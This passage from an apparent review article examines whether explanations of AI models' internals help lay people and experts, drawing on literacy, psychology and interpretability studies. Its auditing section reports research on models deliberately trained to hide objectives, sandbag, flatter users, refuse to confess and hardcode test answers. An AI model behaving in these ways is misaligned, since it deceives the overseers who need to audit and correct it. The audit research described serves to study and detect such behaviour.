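The rises on the other topics also need cautious interpretation. When Zhao and colleagues combined all four topics and adjusted for starting scores, people who used the interactive articles did not score significantly higher afterwards than those who read a PDF (p = .642) or had no lesson (p = .127). Meanwhile, people who used the interactive article on language models rated their own AI literacy at 3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56 before. Without a pre-test and an untaught group, Zhao and colleagues could easily have concluded that interactive lessons raise scores on three topics and lower them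 on the fourth.

### Whether knowing the mechanism changes how people use chatbots

A good quiz score would matter more if the knowledge it measures made people better at using chatbots. Two studies of school students give mixed evidence on this, though the students didn't see a model's internals in either study.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school a text to read before they solved eight maths puzzles. Nineteen of them spent about four minutes on a text that explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, described its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using it. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Each puzzle came with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice was wrong half the time.

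| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Ignored correct advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Right decision about the advice | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, is the share of all puzzles on which students accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Students who had read the full text did slightly worse overall. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but this seems to have made them warier of all its advice without helping them spot the half that was wrong.

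Only the increase in ignoring correct advice was statistically significant (p = .025). The small drop in accepting wrong advice is as inconclusive as the PatchLens quiz result. By a rough calculation, its 95% interval runs from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13, so a sample of 36 students is too small to support the "does not reduce" in the title.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a longer lesson. In a French middle school, 76 students aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they also practised judging answers and rewriting prompts. Two days later, they and 40 other students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

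Students from the workshop accepted the incomplete prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the other students. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%. They were also more accurate in judging the chatbot's answers, and their own final answers scored slightly higher (11.38 versus 10.29 out of 20). Students' ratings of their own AI knowledge had almost no correlation with their performance (r = .01).

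Some of this could be general wariness too. The workshop students also accepted good prompts slightly less often, and they were not significantly better than the other group at telling good prompts from incomplete ones (p = .150). Wariness makes it harder to explain why they judged the answers better, and why rewriting a good prompt did not give them worse answers, as it did for the other students. The comparison is weaker than in the Estonian study because workshop attendance depended on the school's timetable. Clerc and colleagues did not measure ability in science beforehand, so the workshop classes may have been stronger from the start.

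The two studies conflict less than they seem to. One used four minutes of reading and the other two hours of instruction with practice, and they tested different decisions, whether to accept an answer and whether to accept a prompt. The French workshop also combined an explanation of the mechanism with training in the habits that the test measured, so the training alone may explain the whole effect. To find out, researchers would have to teach some classes only the mechanism and others only the habits. PatchLens teaches mainly the mechanism, and its users go back to chatbots that display no layers.

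## Why people can feel they understand when they do not

In the PatchLens trial, one group scored lower on the quiz than the other but rated its own understanding about as highly. Psychologists have studied similar mismatches with zippers, candles and candy, and AI researchers have found them with explanations of fairly simple models. None of their experiments used the internals of a language model, so applying the results to explanations of those internals needs some justification.

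### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
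2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as can openers and zippers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding higher before writing the explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) later described lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but added that scientists may not be so different.

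A drop in ratings shows that people changed their minds, but the second rating could be wrong too. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People may therefore lower their rating for zippers because trying to explain something made them more cautious about everything, without having found any particular gap in what they know about zippers.

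People may feel they understand because they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" and wants operating instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who can operate a device may mistake this ability for knowledge of its mechanism. The same confusion seems likely with chatbots, which people can use every day without having heard of an activation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

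### Jargon in a circular explanation

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with a total of 6,698 people from Prolific. The experiments used topics few people know about, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. Some explanations were circular, meaning they only restated the fact: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version added jargon about "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves", and a third replaced plain words with the jargon.

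In each of the first three experiments, participants read one plain explanation, one with added jargon and one with substituted jargon, each on a different topic. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how satisfying and how comprehensible it was. The explanations were circular in the first experiment, partial in the second and complete in the third. The table shows how much jargon changed the average rating compared with the plain version. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

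| Explanations | Satisfying: jargon added | Satisfying: jargon substituted | Comprehensible: jargon added | Comprehensible: jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular (737 people) | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Partial (734 people) | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete (733 people) | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Replacing plain words with jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and people also found those explanations less comprehensible. Researchers who asked only about satisfaction would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether jargon helped from those who asked only about comprehension. Circular explanations with jargon were still less satisfying than complete ones in plain words, averaging at most about 3.5 for satisfaction compared with at least 4.4.

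Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar words fill it. In a fourth experiment, 1,014 people also rated how many gaps each explanation had. Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.80 points and made them seem to have fewer gaps, but it made no clear difference to satisfaction with complete explanations. Jargon also made the writer sound more like an expert, but it did so for both kinds of explanation, so this effect doesn't explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

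Some readers might have learned something from real jargon, so two more experiments, with 509 and 1,012 people, used invented terms. In the first, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". In the second, the explanations appeared as social media posts. The invented terms still raised satisfaction, by about 0.4 points in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, and ratings of gaps statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase. But participants gave both ratings together, and liking an explanation may have led them to report fewer gaps, which weakens this evidence for the theory.

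Something similar could happen with explanations of circuits. Saying that GPT-2 chose "Mary" because "L9H9 and L9H6 attend to it" nearly repeats that the model picked out Mary. Lay readers might find the technical version more satisfying than the plain one but understand it less, though nobody seems to have tested this. The jargon effect is probably less of a danger in explanations that use mostly everyday words, like many of those from natural language autoencoders.

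### Having to explain it yourself

Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of correcting the inflated ratings. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and rated it again. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. For example, people who had read that scented candles cause cancer through "changes in the replication of bladder cells" had to say how chemicals cause those changes. In the other experiment, 512 people rated four circular explanations, wrote their own explanation of each topic, and then rated the circular ones again.

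Both tasks weakened the effect of jargon but did not remove it. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying by about 0.95 points before the question and 0.55 after it, and by about 1.1 points before people wrote their own explanations and 0.5 after, as calculated from the published estimates. The writers also rated how good another person would think their explanation was. After writing, these ratings fell by 0.42 points if the original explanation had contained jargon and rose by 0.17 if it had not.

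The paper reports no scores for people's answers to the question, and it measures comprehension by self-rating. So it can't show whether the most satisfied people understood less.

The last experiment came closest to measuring performance, by having 421 other people rate the explanations that participants had written. Writers in every condition underrated their own work, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that those who had seen jargon would overrate it. In an unplanned analysis, they then checked whether writers who expected higher ratings received them. About 78% of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon contained no jargon. For these, the ratings writers expected before writing were unrelated to the ratings they received (r = 0.06), and the ratings they expected after writing were weakly related (r = 0.16). When the original was in plain words, the correlation rose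 from 0.15 before writing to 0.30 after.

Even the highest of these correlations is low. The raters were also lay people, and jargon seems to have impressed them too, since explanations that kept it scored 0.92 points higher than those based on plain originals. The writers were predicting what others would think of their explanations, not whether the explanations were right.

Readers may have good reason to find unfamiliar words satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that readers can treat jargon as a placeholder for something experts understand, and in several of their experiments jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert. A patient who treats the jargon in a blood test this way can ask a doctor. Doing the same with a feature label that a language model wrote is riskier, because perhaps no expert has checked the label.

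### What an explanation leaves open

People can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions it does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. The explanations covered models that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. The study used only decision trees and logistic regression because they are simple enough to explain with complete accuracy, so any mistake would come from the reader and not the explanation.

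Participants saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Each explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, one was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. It showed whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher BMI would raise or lower the predicted risk.

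| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of each measurement's importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of predictions as two measurements vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression results. All three are below the 33% that random guessing would give, so many participants must have drawn a conclusion that the explanation did not justify.

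Part of the problem may be that people expect a quiz question to have a definite answer. "Cannot infer" was right for half the statements, but participants chose it less than a quarter of the time. By a rough calculation, they chose it for 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two apart.

On statements that the explanation settled, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. The reverse was true on statements that it left open, although this difference was significant only for the importance chart and the whole model.

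Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most likely to mislead them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people overlook limits in general. The study compared only four kinds of explanation. People understood the whole model least, yet they did about as badly on what it left open as on what the two best-understood explanations left open. They did reliably better only with the explanation based on the smallest change.

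The general failure probably carries over to language models, because explanations of their internals leave much open. Someone who learns that a feature responds to sports statistics may assume the feature makes the model answer Sports, and someone who reads a press account of a model's "thoughts" may assume the text is a complete record of them. Lay readers may also be given a false explanation, a problem that Xuan and colleagues deliberately excluded.

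### Numbers without labels

Training in AI doesn't necessarily protect people from this kind of mistake. Ehsan and colleagues compared computer-science students with lay people and found that both groups had too much faith in the robot that displayed unlabelled numbers, though for different reasons. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The robot always made the move with the highest number, but the numbers contained no information about why one move was better than another.

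The students found this robot less understandable than the one that only announced its moves, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm controlled the robot, although all three robots used the same algorithm. They also thought they could use the numbers to find faults, even though only a small minority had worked out how the numbers related to the moves. Some said their AI course had helped them make sense of the display.

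Lay people had no clear preference when they ranked the robots' intelligence, though on all the other questions they preferred the robot that announced its moves. Some were impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

This resembles the response to invented jargon, and Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that graphics and formulas that people cannot understand could have the same effect. A number such as "66.5% attention" might also impress both groups, lay people because it is obscure and students because they expect to be able to use it. Ehsan and colleagues collected only rankings and comments, so they could not measure how badly either group misunderstood the numbers.

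### Do ratings match successful predictions?

Researchers often ask people to rate explanations because it is quick. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* was an early test of whether such ratings are informative. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal required this because the explanations involved probabilities. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The five kinds of explanation mostly showed which words or attributes mattered to the prediction, or gave similar examples.

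In Hase and Bansal's study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its answer. The study included forward prediction, but Hase and Bansal compared the ratings only with how well participants did at counterfactual prediction, which meant predicting the model's answer to an altered input. For example, the model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. When words in the sentence were changed to "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", its answer became negative. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions about this change were right.

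Higher ratings were not clearly associated with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between explanations rated 5 and those rated 4 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points, and the result for incomes was almost the same. Hase and Bansal state that they have not ruled out an association. The intervals are wide enough to include a useful one. If accuracy rose by five points with each step in rating, it would be about 30 points higher for explanations rated 7 than for those rated 1.

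Students gave some of their highest ratings to an explanation that combined the other four kinds, but it did not clearly improve their predictions, and few of the other explanations did either. Students' accuracy differed significantly from their accuracy before they saw explanations in only two of 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one such difference.

Later results are mixed. In the French school workshop, students' ratings of their own AI knowledge barely correlated with their performance, but in the PatchLens trial, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. The study by Xuan and colleagues suggests one reason for the difference. Its participants rated the explanations whose contents they understood best as the easiest, so ratings may reflect how well people understand what is in an explanation but not whether they notice what is missing.

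Researchers can't avoid the problem by having a language model make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which uses Hase and Bansal's definitions of both tests, warns that a model standing in for the reader can make its predictions without using the explanation.

### Do they match good decisions?

People who predict a model well may not make good decisions with its help. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with two tasks, which used the same 24 photographs of meals but different participants. In the first task, 183 people predicted whether an AI would judge a meal to be above a certain percentage of fat. In the second, people made that judgement themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list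 of the ingredients it had recognised, and each participant saw both kinds.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust in it (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

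People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when it showed similar meals. People who made their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, but they were worse at catching its mistakes with that explanation. A researcher who used only the prediction task would have missed this, because accuracy on that task did not differ between the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

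They suggest that effort explains the difference. People had to study the explanations to predict the AI, and they preferred the kind that took less thought. When they made their own decisions, they could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Explanations did help a little with those decisions. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by always agreeing with it.

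The second task was more realistic than the first, but it was still an online exercise about photographs with nothing at stake. The explanations were also worded slightly differently in the second task, where they included the AI's recommendation, and this may have contributed to the change in preference.

When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations, though with so few people the result could also be chance. If they are right, most studies in which lay people inspected a language model's internals have the same weakness. The participants knew they were there to look at the display, while someone who asks a chatbot how to dispute a bill might ignore it.

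## Using explanations in real work

Most people want an explanation so they can use it, and an application-level test measures whether it improves their work. Researchers have run few such tests on explanations of language-model internals, and in most of the recent ones an AI agent did the work.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors look for behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Researchers can test how well they do this by giving a model a secret objective and asking people to discover it. In an influential exercise of this kind, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were rated, and to conceal this (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

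That success rate does not show how much explanations of the model's internals contributed, and four teams are too few for a reliable comparison of auditors with and without a tool. People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a later exercise in which human auditors could not reliably spot models trained to underperform on tests. Readings from the models' internals showed promise in that exercise but were hard to interpret and trust.

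Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, as Anthropic did in its audit with natural language autoencoders. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

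With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write the openings of many different texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. The tool did not examine the model's internals.

Tools that used the internals did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the 14 models easiest to audit, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five internal tools. On the 28 models with the stronger training against confessing, the rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than without them. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group of models.

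Individual audits show why an accurate label may not help. One model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, and in one version the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone. When it also had an SAE, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight attempts. With the text-continuation tool, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE displayed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A human programmer might have followed up the clue, but the study had no human auditors.

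### Behaviour that nobody planted

A behaviour that researchers have trained into a model may be unusually easy to find by examining the model's internals. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that this training tends to leave traces unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. They instead tested the tools on mistakes and odd behaviour that arose in ordinary use.

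In one case, Gemma 3 27B's explanation of a short program gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. It made the mistake only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names were evidently the cause.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and turned them into a counterfactual prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also consult SAE labels, texts from a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, up to five times per question.

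None of these tools improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when the researchers had another model optimise the instructions for each tool overnight. The tools changed some answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they left out the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and its cause, but hardly ever connected the two. The autoencoder's texts stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. This fits Šekrst and Geld's complaint that such texts identify a state without explaining it.

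The test is a limited guide to real audits. A researcher can alter a model's internals and see what happens, but the predictor could only read them. The cause was always something in the prompt, so a capable model that had read the conversation already had much of the evidence. The questions also have no practical use, because anyone with access to the model could make the change and see the result.

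Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the four published cases in which researchers had traced a behaviour to its cause with a natural language autoencoder, including the model that answered English questions in Russian. They found that Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that researchers needed the tool to come up with the idea, although someone still had to find the faulty training data to confirm the guess.

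### Two tools for people who study models

Researchers have also built tools for people who examine models as part of their work. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that finds SAE features with labels similar to a concept the user types in. The user can then inspect examples, try new text, and strengthen a feature to see how the model's writing changes. In a demonstration, an expert looked up "plant" and found a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". A chart highlighted one text that activated the feature strongly but didn't fit the label. There, "plant" meant a factory, so the feature was responding to the word as well as to the botanical idea.

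People with no training in machine learning can appreciate that correction, but Li and colleagues tested the tool only on 12 computer-science students who had done research on language models and knew at least something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated the tool on ten questions, with averages between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5.

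Li and colleagues do not report how many students found a suitable feature or how long it took, and no comparison group did the same task with an existing tool such as Neuronpedia. The ratings show that the students liked ConceptViz but do not establish whether it helped them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that novices may face difficulties their study did not reveal. For example, one participant said that using the tool well requires knowing that early layers tend to capture concrete patterns and later ones more abstract concepts.

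Kerrigan and colleagues designed SAEfarer for practitioners who work with text classifiers, but they tested it with five PhD students rather than working analysts. In a two-hour video call, each student followed a tutorial, answered practice questions that checked whether they could read the charts, explored the news classifier for 30 minutes, and gave an interview. The trial had no control group and did not measure how many of the classifier's weaknesses the students found, so it can't show whether SAEfarer helped them find more than a plain list of misfiled articles would have.

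In the interviews, students had trouble interpreting some of the classifier's apparent errors. Some features were active on articles that the classifier often got wrong, yet its answers looked reasonable to the students. From the short snippets on the screen, they couldn't tell whether the mistake was the classifier's or that of the person who originally sorted the articles. An analyst would need to know which before changing anything. Some students also typed in text to test what they thought a feature meant, but could not reproduce its behaviour. One of them called SAEfarer "a nice tool, for sure", but thought that the quality of the SAEs would limit it.

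### Chess lessons from inside AlphaZero

The clearest template for an application-level test comes from chess. AlphaZero is a program that learned to play far better than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internals for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. But AlphaZero is not a language model, and the grandmasters were among the world's leading chess experts.

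When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and chooses one. Schut and colleagues recorded the activations along the chosen continuation (*z*⁺) and along worse ones (*z*⁻). They then looked for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, that satisfies this condition at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

Suppose each activation had two numbers, and the activations at two steps were (2, 1) and (3, 1) in the chosen continuation and (1, 3) and (1, 2) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) would qualify because it gives 2 and 3 for the chosen continuation and 1 and 1 for the rejected one. Such a direction represents what the researchers call a concept, something that AlphaZero's plan promotes and the alternatives don't.

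The researchers kept only concepts that could be taught. The first student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the full program in the relevant positions. The researchers trained it on examples of a concept and checked how often it matched the full program in new positions. A copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts fit AlphaZero's games no better than human games.

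One concept that survived involves manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. In one position, AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would instead capture with a rook and press their attack on the black king.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles based on those concepts, usually four per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

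| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. For their counts, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which would make the gain much less certain.

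The study also had no human control group, such as a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions. The researchers did make that comparison for the program's earlier version. They acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. With so few puzzles per concept, the later ones may also have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

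The design is still worth copying because it measures performance on new problems that matter to the participants. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a course page on interpretability, classes the study as application-grounded. Puzzles are a normal part of chess training, but the study didn't measure whether the players later won more games, so its test is closer to the shortened expert task that Doshi-Velez and Kim allow when the full task takes too long.

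Chess also makes the test simpler than it would be for a language model. The puzzles test forward prediction, since the right answer is whatever AlphaZero plays. Because AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster, learning to predict its moves also makes a person better at chess, whereas learning to predict GPT-2 doesn't make anyone a better writer.

The grandmasters never received a label or description of any concept. One improved from none out of four to two out of four on a concept whose common thread the researchers struggled to describe. People can therefore learn something useful from a model's internals before anyone can put it into words. Their learning probably depended on their expertise, and Schut and colleagues expect that other learners may need more than examples.

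### Doctors and lawyers

Medicine and law seem natural places to test explanations of language models on experts in other fields, and researchers have begun building such explanations. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied medical search at Doctolib, a French health-technology company. Their system uses a language model to convert a question and every passage in a medical library into lists of numbers. An SAE turns these lists into features, and the system ranks passages by how closely their features match the question's.

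One question asked what laboratory monitoring newborn patients need while taking oral retinoids, and how often. The program ranked a passage with the answer only 23rd. A passage that did not answer the question scored higher because it explicitly mentioned laboratory tests, retinoids and surveillance. The feature for infant health favoured the right passage, but the other features outweighed it. A doctor could probably see from these four labels what had gone wrong, and might rephrase the question to stress the patient's age. But Bouchacourt and Brison state that their work involved no human subjects, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do this or whether it would help them find better answers.

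Work on medical images is at a similar stage. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), models both write and judge the descriptions of features. *MedSAE* (2025) also uses a model to name features, such as "right upper lobe consolidation with possible cavitation", and states that validation by medical experts "remains necessary".

In law, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect from a model's activations whether a passage contains fact patterns defined by legal experts. It proposes having experts judge what a passage expresses, then checking whether the features predict their judgement. This would be a useful test of the features against lawyers' knowledge, but it would not test whether the features help lawyers do their work. The paper describes the study as a proof of concept on controlled narratives.

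No well-known test has compared how doctors or lawyers do their own work with and without explanations of a language model's internals, though lesser-known tests may exist. For now, the claim that such explanations would help these professions rests on examples like the retinoid search.

### Whether specialists can read for everyone else

If explanations of internals are most useful to people who already know a lot, the public may not need to understand them. Most airline passengers couldn't interpret a maintenance log, but they are safer because engineers can. Specialists could likewise study a model's features and circuits, fix the problems they find, and tell everyone else the result. This would avoid the work of translating every label into plain words, the risk of losing accuracy in translation, and the risk of wrong labels misleading lay readers.

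The main objection is that the public would then have to trust the specialists. Passengers have good grounds for trusting engineers, because they would hear about it if planes often crashed. Specialists in model internals don't have a comparable record. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the tools are most needed for questions whose answers no other method can check, such as whether a model has privately recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic used the tools on such questions in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which report how it tested those models, and it hedged most of the findings. The hedging is honest, but it means that the specialists themselves don't know how far to rely on their tools. These specialists also worked for Anthropic, which sells the models.

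Audits of models with planted behaviours could help build a track record, because the people who planted the behaviours know the right answers. If an audit team could show that it finds six planted behaviours in ten, a regulator could use that figure without knowing what a feature is. But the figure might not apply to real models. Across all the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, their agent's average success rate was 51.3% on the group of models that was easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed only in how the researchers had trained the behaviours in and taught the models to hide them, and nobody knows which group a future commercial model would resemble.

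Expertise outside machine learning also matters. An interpretability researcher might look at the features in the retinoid search and see a good match on three topics out of four, but it takes some medical knowledge to recognise that the fourth, the patient's age, was the most important part of the question. Specialists who read explanations on behalf of patients would therefore need help from doctors, who are non-specialists in the sense used here.

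Delegating to specialists works best when the public only has to decide whether to accept a product that others have checked. It doesn't work for someone who sees a dashboard beside a chatbot and has to decide whether to believe the next answer, because no specialist is there to interpret the dashboard. It also isn't enough for a judge or legislator who hears two specialists disagree. These people don't need to know the details of a circuit, but they do need to understand what a specialist is claiming and how often such claims turn out to be wrong.

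## How to design a test for non-specialists

A judge or a patient will most likely learn about a model's internals from a sentence or two by a specialist, and an ordinary experiment could measure how well they understand it. Barez and colleagues outline such a test, in which people use an explanation to predict what a model will do on new inputs, identify the cause of an error, or propose a fix. The researchers compare their success with that of people who had no explanation. In another task, several people each explain the same evidence, such as the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and the researchers measure how much their explanations agree.

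The outline leaves the experimenter to choose the questions, the control groups and the number of participants. According to the outline, expertise can also distort the results, because an explanation that interpretability researchers understand may be unclear to experts in other fields, and vice versa.

### One explanation in four versions

For example, before describing the effect of the sports-statistics feature in the news classifier, researchers would have to switch the feature off and check that the model becomes less likely to answer Sports. If it does, they would randomly assign people to four groups. Each group would read something different, then answer the same questions about the feature.

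| Group | What they read |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "This part of the model responds to some articles and affects how the model files them." |
| Shuffled | "This part of the model responds to mentions of nuclear weapons. When it responds, the model is more likely to file the article under World." |
| Technical | "This SAE feature activates on tokens in statistics from a sporting event. It increases the logit of the Sports class." |
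| Plain | "This part of the model responds to statistics from a sporting event. When it responds, the model is more likely to file the article under Sports." |

The difference in scores between the plain group and the group with no explanation measures how much the explanation adds to what people can guess from the questions. If the group with no explanation does well, the questions probably reveal their answers, as the number of marks did in automatic fuzzing tests.

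The shuffled explanation has the same form and almost the same length as the plain one, so a difference in scores between the two groups must come from the content. But a shuffled explanation can push people towards wrong answers. If the scores were 55% with no explanation, 45% with a shuffled one and 70% with the plain one, the plain explanation would have raised scores by 15 points, not by the 25 points that separate the plain and shuffled groups.

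Comparing the plain and technical groups isolates the effect of the wording, as long as both versions make the same claims. The plain version therefore has no added examples, such as "points and rebounds", which would give its readers extra information. The comparison should use people's answers rather than their ratings, because jargon can make an explanation both more satisfying and harder to understand.

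A single feature may be unusually easy to understand, so a full test would use several. *PatchLens* treated both its participants and its questions as samples from larger populations, so that its result would not depend on the particular questions asked. A test can treat features the same way.

### Four kinds of question

| Kind | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Forward prediction | "Okafor scored 31 points in a 104–97 win." Does this part of the model respond to this text? If researchers switch it off, will the model become more or less likely to file the text under Sports? |
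| Near miss | "Markets scored a third straight win, gaining 31 points." Does this part of the model respond? |
| What the explanation does not license | "Without this part, the model could not recognise sports articles." Is this true, is it false, or does the explanation not say? |
| Small decision | You are an editor with time to check one article. Which has the model more likely misfiled under Sports: a report on a football club's profits that lists its recent scores, or a report on a bank's profits? |

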